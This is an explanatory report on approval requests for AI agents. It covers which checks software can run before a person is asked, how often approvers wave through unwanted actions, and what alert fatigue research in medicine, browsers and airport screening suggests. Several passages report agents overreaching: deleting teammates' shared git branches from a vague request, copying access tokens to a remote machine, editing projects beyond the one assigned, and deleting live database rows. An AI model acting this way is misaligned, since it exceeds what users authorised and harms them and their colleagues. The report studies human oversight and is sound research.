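# Approval requests for AI agents: what machines should check and what people should decide

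## What is an approver of an agent's action being asked to decide?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending e-mail or making payments. Many agents stop before some of these actions and ask a person for permission. This message is called an approval request, and the person who answers it is the approver. The approver is often the agent's own user, and sometimes a colleague whose job is to review what the agent does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask people to approve individual actions while the agent works.

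### How a system holds an action

Agents act through tool calls. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) defines a tool call as the name of a tool, such as "send e-mail" or "run SQL query", together with its arguments, such as the e-mail's recipient and text. The model only writes the call, and other software has to execute it, so a system can intervene before the call runs. In the product Shaw studied, a policy service checks every call and either allows it, denies it, or requires a person's approval.

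After the third answer, Anthropic's developer kit for agents that run on its Claude models passes the tool's name and inputs to a function written by the application's developer. The function shows them to the user, and execution stays paused until the function returns a reply, however long that takes. The user can allow the call, allow it with altered inputs, allow it and save a rule so that matching calls skip the prompt next time, or refuse it and tell the agent why. Cloudflare offers developers an approval step that can stay open for months, and its sample program for expense claims validates the claim before the wait starts.

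If an action has to wait for approval, even briefly, the action that runs may differ from the one the approver saw. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software that guards against this. The system saves the whole call, including its parameters and the records they refer to, before it sends the approval request, and after approval it resumes from the saved copy. The guarantee that an approval covers only the exact action the approver saw is called binding.

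### Sanity and intent

Someone asked to approve "Delete these 14 branches?" has to answer several questions at once. Some are about the action and the world it would act on, such as whether the command is complete, whether its target exists, whether a rule forbids it, and whether it would work. These are sanity checks, which can be done without knowing what the responsible person wants. A judgement of intent requires that knowledge, because the approver must decide whether the responsible person wants this action, with these effects, now.

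Neither label is a standard term, but the literature draws similar distinctions. Wang and colleagues contrast syntactic decisions, which a program can make by matching patterns, with semantic ones, such as whether to delete all temporary files in a project folder, which may be safe or do serious damage depending on how the user works. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that permission systems should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, makes nearly the same distinction without naming it. It requires the server that provides a tool to validate inputs and control access, and it recommends that the application on the user's side show those inputs and ask for confirmation of sensitive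 operations.

Other published criteria mix the two. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a system that decides when an agent should stop and ask. Its labelling instructions send a tool call to a person if a safety-critical parameter is missing, the authority behind the call is hearsay, the call is irreversible and high in impact, or several objects could be the one meant. Software can detect a missing parameter without help, even if a person must then supply it, but it can't settle on its own which of several matching files the user meant.

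### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, draws on an internal incident log and includes a case that illustrates the distinction. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

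In the version-control program Git, a branch is a separate line of work on a project. Programmers keep branches on their own machines and on a server the whole team uses, and Git does not synchronise the two automatically. "Old branches" could therefore mean the user's private copies or the ones that colleagues also rely on. Suppose the system pauses before deleting the 14 branches on its list and requests the user's approval.

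A program can look up much of what the user might wonder about. It can find out whether the branches exist by querying the server. The list on the user's own machine isn't enough, because it shows the branches as they were at the last contact with the server and can include some that a colleague has since removed, according to *Remote Branches*, a chapter of the handbook on Git's website. The program can also check whether this account may delete the branches. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* explains that deletion on that hosting service requires write access, and that nobody can delete a branch that belongs to an open pull request, which is a pending proposal to merge the branch's changes. Finally, the program can do a dry run, a simulation that reports what an action would change without changing it. The Git manual page hosted by Arch Linux describes a built-in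 option for this, which does everything except send the updates.

Whether the branches can be restored is also a question of fact, but the answer is less clear-cut. Anthropic classes the deletion as irreversible. According to Git's handbook, the command removes only a pointer, the server generally keeps the underlying data until its next clear-out, and recovery is often easy. GitHub also lets users restore the head branch of a closed pull request, which is the branch that holds the proposed changes. So it might be possible to restore 11 of the 14 branches at the press of a button, and the other three only if somebody notices soon. A program can work this out for each branch, but an approver can't do so from a list of names.

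The approver must still decide whether the user meant to include the shared copies at all. No query to the server can answer that, though facts can help narrow it down. Including the shared copies looks like a fair reading of the request if the user created all 14 branches and merged every one a year ago, but much less so if nine belong to colleagues. Similarly, a program can date the last change to each branch but cannot look up whether this user counts six months as "old". Anthropic's stated reasons for blocking the command include that the request was vague and the user may have meant only local branches. The user may also never have thought about the server until asked, in which case they form an intention only in response to the approval request.

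### Intent written down earlier

Standing policy falls between the two kinds of question. A standing rule is an instruction, set in advance, to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions. For example, a team that must not lose its release branches will often have protected them before it used any agents, and a program can read that protection through the interface described in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for protected branches*. A program can test an action against such a rule without knowing what anyone currently wants, so the test works like any other sanity check. The rule itself, however, is a written record of what somebody wanted earlier.

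Wang and colleagues value rules for this reason. A user who writes that the agent may read only files in the project folder has stated an intention directly, and software can enforce it the same way every time without having to infer it. Systems usually apply such rules before asking a person. In Anthropic's kit, a matching deny rule blocks the call without a prompt, even in the mode that otherwise bypasses permissions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives the general procedure, which is to apply deny rules first, then allow rules, and refer any remaining calls to a person.

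Rules settle less than they appear to, though. A user who protects the release branches doesn't necessarily want all the others deleted. The user may have set a rule permitting deletions last month to save some clicking, and that rule doesn't establish that today's task calls for one. Yan (2026) writes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that "user preference is not task authorization". A rule that tells the system to ask decides nothing in advance and only guarantees that someone will be asked.

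### What can go wrong, and how to count it

Overreach is an action by an agent that goes beyond what the user asked for, even if it is meant to help. Several researchers call it overeagerness. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish it from sabotage, in which a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's. In one case they collected from developers' own reports, an OpenAI model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked only to keep the job alive. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats overreach as a problem of authorization, not capability, because users rarely list what is off limits and the agent has to infer it.

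Sanity checks can miss overreach. A practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had given an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The files existed, the agent had permission to edit them, and the edits evidently worked, so only someone who knew the task could have objected.

The person approving an action has to pay attention, and there are several terms for the ways people stop doing so. Rubber-stamping is approving without an examination that could have led to refusal. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes this from interviews with 12 regular AI users, some of whom approved commands without reading them and cared only whether the final result worked. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system indicates without seeking or weighing other evidence. Habituation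 is responding less to a signal because it has been repeated. Alert fatigue is paying less attention to alerts when there are many and few of them matter. When the alerts are approval requests, it is called approval fatigue.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and it names approval fatigue as a reason for building an alternative. We can't tell from that percentage alone whether users are paying attention, because a perfectly attentive approver would also accept 93% if that were the share of proposed actions the users wanted. We also need to know the prevalence, which is the share of requests reaching the approver that should be refused. In Yan's experiment, the prevalence was 39% (7 of 18 requests) in the arm where participants ruled on every action themselves, because Yan had scripted the agent's day that way. It is presumably much lower in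 ordinary work.

Two further rates describe how good a check is, whether a machine or a person performs it. The miss rate is the share of unwanted actions that the check lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of wanted actions that it stops. Anthropic calls these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Making a check stricter generally lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate.

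In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of which the user would not want. Automated checks with a miss rate of 20% stop 40 of those 50, and with a false alarm rate of 2% they also stop 19 of the 950 good ones. That leaves the approver with 941 requests, ten of which should be refused. The prevalence of unwanted actions has dropped from 5% to about 1%.

### The proposal

Pre-validation means all the automated checks a system runs on an action before asking a person to approve it. The proposal is for these checks to test first whether the action is sane. An action that is malformed, forbidden or bound to fail would go back to the agent without a person reviewing it. The approver would see only actions that are well formed, permitted and likely to work, and would only have to decide whether they wanted them. In the branch case, instead of asking the user to vet a command,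 the request could read: "These 14 branches are on the shared server, and nine of them are your colleagues'. Did you mean these, or only the copies on your machine?"

Leaving sanity checks to machines and intent to people raises three main difficulties. First, machines can also judge some intent. Anthropic's coding agent already uses a classifier that tries to block whatever the user has not authorised, so people need not make every judgement about intent. Second, prior checks may make the approver less careful. In an experiment with 36 participants, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often missed defects in code that had passed its automated checks, and felt confident while they did so. Third, intent is hard to judge from a single step, since a deletion that looks reasonable alone may belong to a plan that the user would have rejected.

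## Do people catch unwanted actions when an agent asks for approval?

The main experimental evidence comes from Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that the company's coding agent would stop asking most users to approve each action. About six in seven participants in the experiment approved a command they should have refused.

### One swapped request

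Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the request did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

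Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, the new default, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks them or lets them run. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed.

The earlier figures imply that tester and machine both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110. If either one could have vetoed a command, the pair would have stopped 943, just six more than the machine stopped alone. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands the machine missed, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it caught. This is discouraging for any plan to have people catch what a machine misses, although these testers were answering a steady stream of mostly routine requests. Someone who saw only a few doubtful cases a day might do better.

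Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains some of this drop, but it can't explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. The testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start, since people who click without reading reach the fiftieth request sooner. Choosing at random when to swap in the dangerous command would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic does not mention doing so.

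### How far the result carries over

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer who approves a bad command at work can lose files or leak a password, whereas a tester could recognise that a command was bad and approve it anyway because it would only affect a test machine. The vendor recorded the answer but not the reason, so that tester counts the same as one who never read the command. This would make people seem less careful than they are in their own projects. However, the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, and the published figures can't show which effect was larger.

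Each tester also met only one dangerous request. This makes the experiment more like ordinary work, where such requests are rare, but it leaves two explanations for the result. About one tester in seven may be a careful reader who would refuse nearly every dangerous command. Or all the testers may read requests occasionally, each with about a one-in-seven chance of reading the dangerous one. An organisation could solve much of the problem by choosing its approvers well only if the first explanation is right. Giving each person several dangerous requests would have shown which explanation was correct, but it might have alerted the testers to the study's purpose.

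It isn't clear how much the testers knew about commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but paid developers in the caption of its chart, as reproduced in Willison's (2026) blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who seldom uses a command line could read a dangerous command carefully and still not see the danger. Anthropic describes the commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't judge how hard the task was.

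The comparison with auto mode counts the unwanted actions that were caught but not the harmless ones that were blocked, so a machine that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had earlier measured a false alarm rate of only 0.4% for auto mode on its own employees' work, but there is no matching figure for the testers, who may also have refused some harmless commands.

Finally, Anthropic designed the experiment and used it to promote a feature of its own product. Willison accepts the main conclusion that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He would like more independent confirmation of the post's separate claim about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic had conceded in its earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who reviews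 every action carefully. The experiment doesn't contradict that, because it measured what hired testers did when left to themselves, and a person determined to read everything may do far better.

Anthropic also studied users' real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Users in manual mode also may not have clicked "allow" on every harmful action, because many users have rules that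 let commands run without a request.

### What a 97% approval rate can and can't show

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to take a single action, up from the 93% it reported earlier. The company accepts that most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but it infers from the high rate that many users approve requests by reflex.

The inference may be right, but the number can't support it alone, any more than the 93% could. It depends on the prevalence p, the miss rate m and the false alarm rate f:

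approval rate = p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f).

Careful and careless approvers can both have a 97% approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are unwanted. One approver reads everything and refuses exactly those 30. Another reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, of which, on average, about one is unwanted. Both approve 97% of requests, but the first has a miss rate of zero and the second a miss rate of about 97%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users have grown careless or that the agent has become better at proposing what they want.

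Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of single actions, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but the rate could also be higher because a plan contains many decisions, and a user can reject it over any one of them. If each step independently had a 3% chance of being objectionable, a perfectly attentive reader would reject 39% of 16-step plans. Asking for changes to a plan is also a normal part of working with an agent, and is easy to do before the agent has acted. The 39% rate still shows that these users will reject an agent's proposal when they have a reason to.

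The settings people choose are better evidence of how they feel about being asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a request. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which in practice also allows any shell command. Anthropic does not say clearly whether those are shares of all users or only of users with rules, so between a quarter and a half of users have in effect switched off approval for shell commands. 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses requests.

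Experienced users are even more likely to approve actions automatically. Earlier usage data from Anthropic, summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, shows new users approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions doing so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps instead of 5%. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone, but it is much less useful against a deletion or a leaked password, because the interruption comes after the action.

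### What practitioners say they do

People's own accounts help explain the clicking, though they may not be fully reliable. Salerno and colleagues interviewed their 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then based their survey on the interviews. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 went on to the questions about permission requests. They could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look at only part of the request, with 31.8% checking which file it names and 25.2% concentrating on the command or the title.

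Most of them (76.6%) look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% look harder at unexpected requests. Fewer (30.8%) are more careful at work than on personal projects. A third said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees' reasons included familiar-looking requests, deadlines, the large number of requests, and the safety of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do. One said they "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

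If people look harder at risky actions, their overall approval rate could be high without much danger, because they would approve file reads quickly but check deletions carefully. Anthropic's result is hard to reconcile with this, because most testers approved the swapped commands, which were supposed to be obviously dangerous. This may be partly because an approver has to read a request at least briefly to find out that it deserves a closer reading.

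Other survey results also suggest that people overrate their own attention and understanding. When Salerno and colleagues asked about attention in general, 70.1% said that they pay close attention to permissions, so more than a fifth of respondents claimed close attention without claiming to read the requests carefully. In the full sample, 73% believed that they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent. The researchers suspect that the share of people who grow less careful is higher than the third who admitted it. They had recruited through professional contacts and online forums, which probably attracted people with strong views about agents.

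*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, asked 203 developers directly how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review, and 64% said they often do so for at least one kind. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who review code carefully were only slightly more careful about actions. Among those who thoroughly review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

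Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavier use could otherwise have explained it, because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

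These findings don't show how often people miss unwanted actions. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, and they did not ask about rules that allow some actions in advance. A developer whose rules already allow every harmless action is asked only about the rest, so the same answer is more worrying from that developer than from one with no rules. Wu and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether people review less closely as requests pile up within a session.

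### Do reviewers get careless, or do they learn to trust?

People can reasonably scrutinize an agent less after seeing it get things right a hundred times. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish this earned trust from habituation by studying reviews of pull requests that coding agents had submitted to public GitHub projects. These reviews differ from approval requests in an important way, because the reviewer judges finished code before it joins the project, and the agent isn't waiting in the middle of a task. But the reviewers were doing real work, and the study used records of their actions rather than their recollections.

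The data cover 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten such pull requests over about seven months in 2025. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early half and a late half, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change. Sorting all the reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time gives a steeper rise, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. The early-late comparison is safer, since the last tenth may contain a larger share of reviews by the people who reviewed the most. Many reviews contain only comments, so the low approval rates don't mean that reviewers rejected most of the code. Explicit requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews in the first tenth to 5.6% in the last.

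Meanwhile, reviewers wrote less. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the words in them from 18.6 to 13.5. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most generally also had the largest drop in comments. The typical wait for a review after a pull request was opened rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but Yu and colleagues think this reflects longer queues rather than slower reading.

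They checked several innocent explanations for the rise in approval. The pull requests did not get smaller. A statistical model fitted separately for each reviewer linked approval to the number of earlier reviews and hardly at all to the date, although the two are hard to separate because they rise together for any one person. The reviewers did not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose. Reviewers who dealt with more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, which is evidence against an improvement in just one of them.

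These checks can't rule out the possibility that all the agents improved, and all four of the main ones received updates during the period. Better code from agents would raise their approval rates across several products at once, without raising approval rates for people, and would also draw fewer comments. Yu and colleagues treat the fall in comments as their best evidence for habituation, because a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agent would inspect the code as thoroughly as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. The rise in approvals and fall in comments are therefore at most suggestive evidence of carelessness.

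Anthropic's experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters knew that the swapped command was bad. A tester may have reasonably trusted the agent after 50 harmless requests, but that trust still led to the wrong answer on the next one. Earned trust can therefore fail to stop a rare bad action in the same way that habituation can.

### When people know there is something to find

People do considerably better when they expect trouble. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The game warned players about threats, which made up about 34% of the commands, and the average player missed one in three. While 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so without blocking more than a fifth of the safe commands. In Yan's experiment, where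 39% of the requests were for overreach, participants who ruled on every action approved 40% of the overreaching requests.

The miss rate was between a third and two-fifths where bad requests were common, and 86% where a single one appeared in a long run of harmless ones. The studies differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to prevalence. Players in the game, for example, were told what to look for and were scored. Still, an organisation that tests its approvers with a batch of suspicious requests should expect them to do better than they would when such requests are rare.

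Across these different methods, people approve a substantial share of the actions they are supposed to stop, and many say they don't read every request. None of the studies measured how often people miss unwanted actions in their own projects, where such actions occur at their usual rate. The studies also didn't establish whether people who approved a bad request hadn't read it, hadn't understood it, or had understood it and didn't mind. Each of these problems would need a different remedy.

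The swapped commands in Anthropic's experiment were obviously dangerous, and auto mode recognised most of them. Developers usually complain about agents for other reasons. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in because of a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, and 51% because of changes beyond what they had asked for, while only 34% mentioned a risky command. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 logged coding sessions from open-source developers, found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against its output in 45.7%, often with corrections or reports that something had failed. People evidently notice when finished work isn't what they wanted. None of these studies tested whether people would notice before the agent acted, if machines had already settled the technical questions and people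 only had to decide whether the action was what they wanted.

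## Why do people stop reading warnings and requests?

Researchers studied inattention among doctors, web users, airport screeners and pilots long before they studied AI agents. Their work suggests at least four causes. People may receive too many alerts that don't matter, see the same message so often that they no longer take it in, find problems so rarely that they stop looking carefully, or rely on a machine because it is usually right. A long run of harmless approval requests could produce all four at once, so it is hard to say why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. The causes are still worth separating because a remedy for one may not work for another.

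### Too many alerts that don't matter

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software often checks it against the patient's other drugs and alerts the doctor if two of them might interact. The doctor can then cancel the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. A smaller meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. Labelling an alert as severe doesn't seem to help much by itself. At the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, prescribers overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction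 clinical decision support system*.

Override rates have the same weakness as approval rates, because they include correct decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode alerts most often, and classed 68.2% as appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* collected such judgements from 23 studies, in which the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Few potential interactions cause harm. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts from five Australian hospitals and found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) had harmed the patient. A doctor who overrides nearly every alert will usually be right, which is presumably how the habit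 forms.

"Alert fatigue" could mean that people have too many alerts to sort through, or that they become less responsive to any one alert over time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to tell these apart using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder about recommended care. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, as it should have if clinicians were becoming less responsive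 to them over time.

That last result is based on only six reminders. Ancker and colleagues also cite another study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The comparison is also between different clinicians, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that useless and repeated alerts do more damage than a heavy workload.

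Sending fewer alerts has helped less than one might hope. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes how Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing alerts about drug interactions of intermediate severity. Among orders that raised a single alert, the number of interaction alerts fell by 77%, but the share that doctors accepted rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%. This may overstate the gain in attention, since the earlier figure includes the intermediate alerts, which doctors may have had better reasons to override. Doctors paid no more attention than before to warnings about duplicate prescriptions. They also withdrew fewer orders after a lone interaction alert, 175 compared with 398 before the change, so the hospital may have lost some useful warnings.

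Separating alerts by severity looks more promising. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts at two academic medical centres that used the same interaction-checking service. Only one hospital presented alerts differently depending on their severity. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts the figures were 100% and 34%, but the tiered hospital's software blocked those orders, so the 100% doesn't show whether anyone read the alert. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence because doctors could override them, and compliance with those was again 29% and 10%. The two hospitals had different staff, so tiering may not account for all of the difference.

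In 2015 Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston went in the opposite direction, replacing its own strongly tiered system for outpatients with a commercial one that interrupted doctors in much the same way for every alert. Acceptance of medium-severity alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Interruptions also became more than five times as frequent, and many of the new alerts were less important, but that can't be the whole explanation, because doctors also became less likely to accept warnings about the same pairs of drugs. The old system had shown an alert as soon as the doctor chose a drug. The new one showed alerts only when the doctor was signing the orders, when changing course meant redoing work, and it let the doctor dismiss a whole batch with one click. The hospital then hid the least severe alerts, which halved the total. Acceptance of the most severe ones rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, so cutting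 the number of alerts helped, but it recovered little of what the hospital had lost.

A better measure is whether patients receive fewer dangerous drug combinations. In a randomised trial, nine Dutch intensive care units switched at different times to a system that raised alerts only for drug interactions that are high-risk in intensive care. Under the new system, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. Four of the units had used no interaction alerts beforehand, so part of the improvement may have come from having alerts at all. Choosing which alerts to keep also takes a lot of work. Brigham's pharmacists and physicians had spent two decades refining the list that the commercial system replaced.

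Alerts can still be useful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. Even if people override four alerts in five, the system can do a lot of good if the one they follow prevents an injury.

### The same message again

Habituation depends on how familiar a message looks, so it can matter even when people see few messages. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept*, showed versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice look voluntary reduced consent. They conclude that years of compulsory licence agreements had taught people to click "accept" on anything that looked like one.

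If that is right, people can be habituated to an approval request the first time they see it, because they have already dismissed thousands of similar boxes elsewhere. That may partly explain why most of Anthropic's testers approved even the dangerous commands that came early.

Button layout can add to the problem. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, an experiment on cookie dialogs, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) found that people who saw a highlighted default button accepted cookies for more purposes than a control group did. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen, and regretted it more often.

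The best evidence that people don't inevitably ignore warnings comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million warnings in May and June 2013. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. The browsers based these warnings on a list with very few false positives, so people who had heeded one before had little reason to regret it.

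People bypassed warnings much more often when the browser couldn't verify a website's identity, which often happens because a harmless site is badly configured. Firefox users bypassed 33% of these warnings and Chrome users 70.2%. Bypassing the warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. Firefox also remembered the user's decision about a site by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Either difference could have produced the gap, and the two browsers may have had different kinds of users. Akhawe and Felt found other evidence that people pay less attention to warnings they see often, and that technically skilled users ignore more warnings.

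Google later redesigned the Chrome warning to steer people visually towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. This remedy doesn't carry over easily to AI agents. A browser warning should ideally stop everyone, because going back is a minor inconvenience and going on may be disastrous. But most approval requests are for actions the user wants, so pushing people towards "refuse" would mostly stop good work. Firefox's practice of not asking again about something the user has already decided does carry over, provided that the agent's next action really is the same.

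The earlier laboratory studies that Akhawe and Felt review suggest that people are more likely to ignore warnings when they have nothing at stake, as was the case for the testers in Anthropic's experiment. In one study, 53% of all participants went past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's 86% miss rate may therefore be too high for developers working on their own projects.

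In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain imaging and eye tracking to measure habituation as people saw repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight. It fell much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. In a three-week field experiment by the same researchers, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less and less, but changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline.

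Changing the appearance of a request is easy, but it makes requests harder to use for people who do read them. They learn where to find the command, the target and the recipient, and have to search again whenever the layout changes. Changing the appearance also only slows habituation, and it can't make a useless request worth reading.

### Rarely finding anything

An airport screener may look at thousands of bags without seeing a weapon. To study the effect of such rarity, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the pictures did, they missed 30% and were also quicker to answer that there was no tool.

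In later experiments, published as *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people at low prevalence were about as able as before to tell targets from other objects, but required more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, explains why they might. Suppose that an approver wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, and that p is the prevalence of unwanted actions. The approver should refuse a request only if its features are more typical of unwanted actions than of wanted ones by a factor of at least

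(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

If both errors are equally bad, the factor is 1 when half of the requests are bad and 99 when 1% are, so even a sensible policy will miss some targets. But the two errors are seldom equally bad. If wrongly approving a deletion is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing one, the factor at 1% prevalence falls back to 1, and the approver should be as suspicious as someone who expects half of the requests to be bad. People don't seem to make this correction reliably. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of getting volunteers to report targets more readily at low prevalence, and most failed.

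One method that did work was to give the volunteers short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they learned at once whether each answer was right. They then stayed more willing to report targets when these became rare again. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of the same method with 125 new screeners. Like the volunteers, the screeners missed more threats when threats were rare and did better after a burst of practice. But they were fresh from training and looking at simulated bags, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit would last in a real job. The practice also takes time, and people who report targets more readily raise more false alarms. Airports use a related method, inserting images of fake threats among those of real bags.

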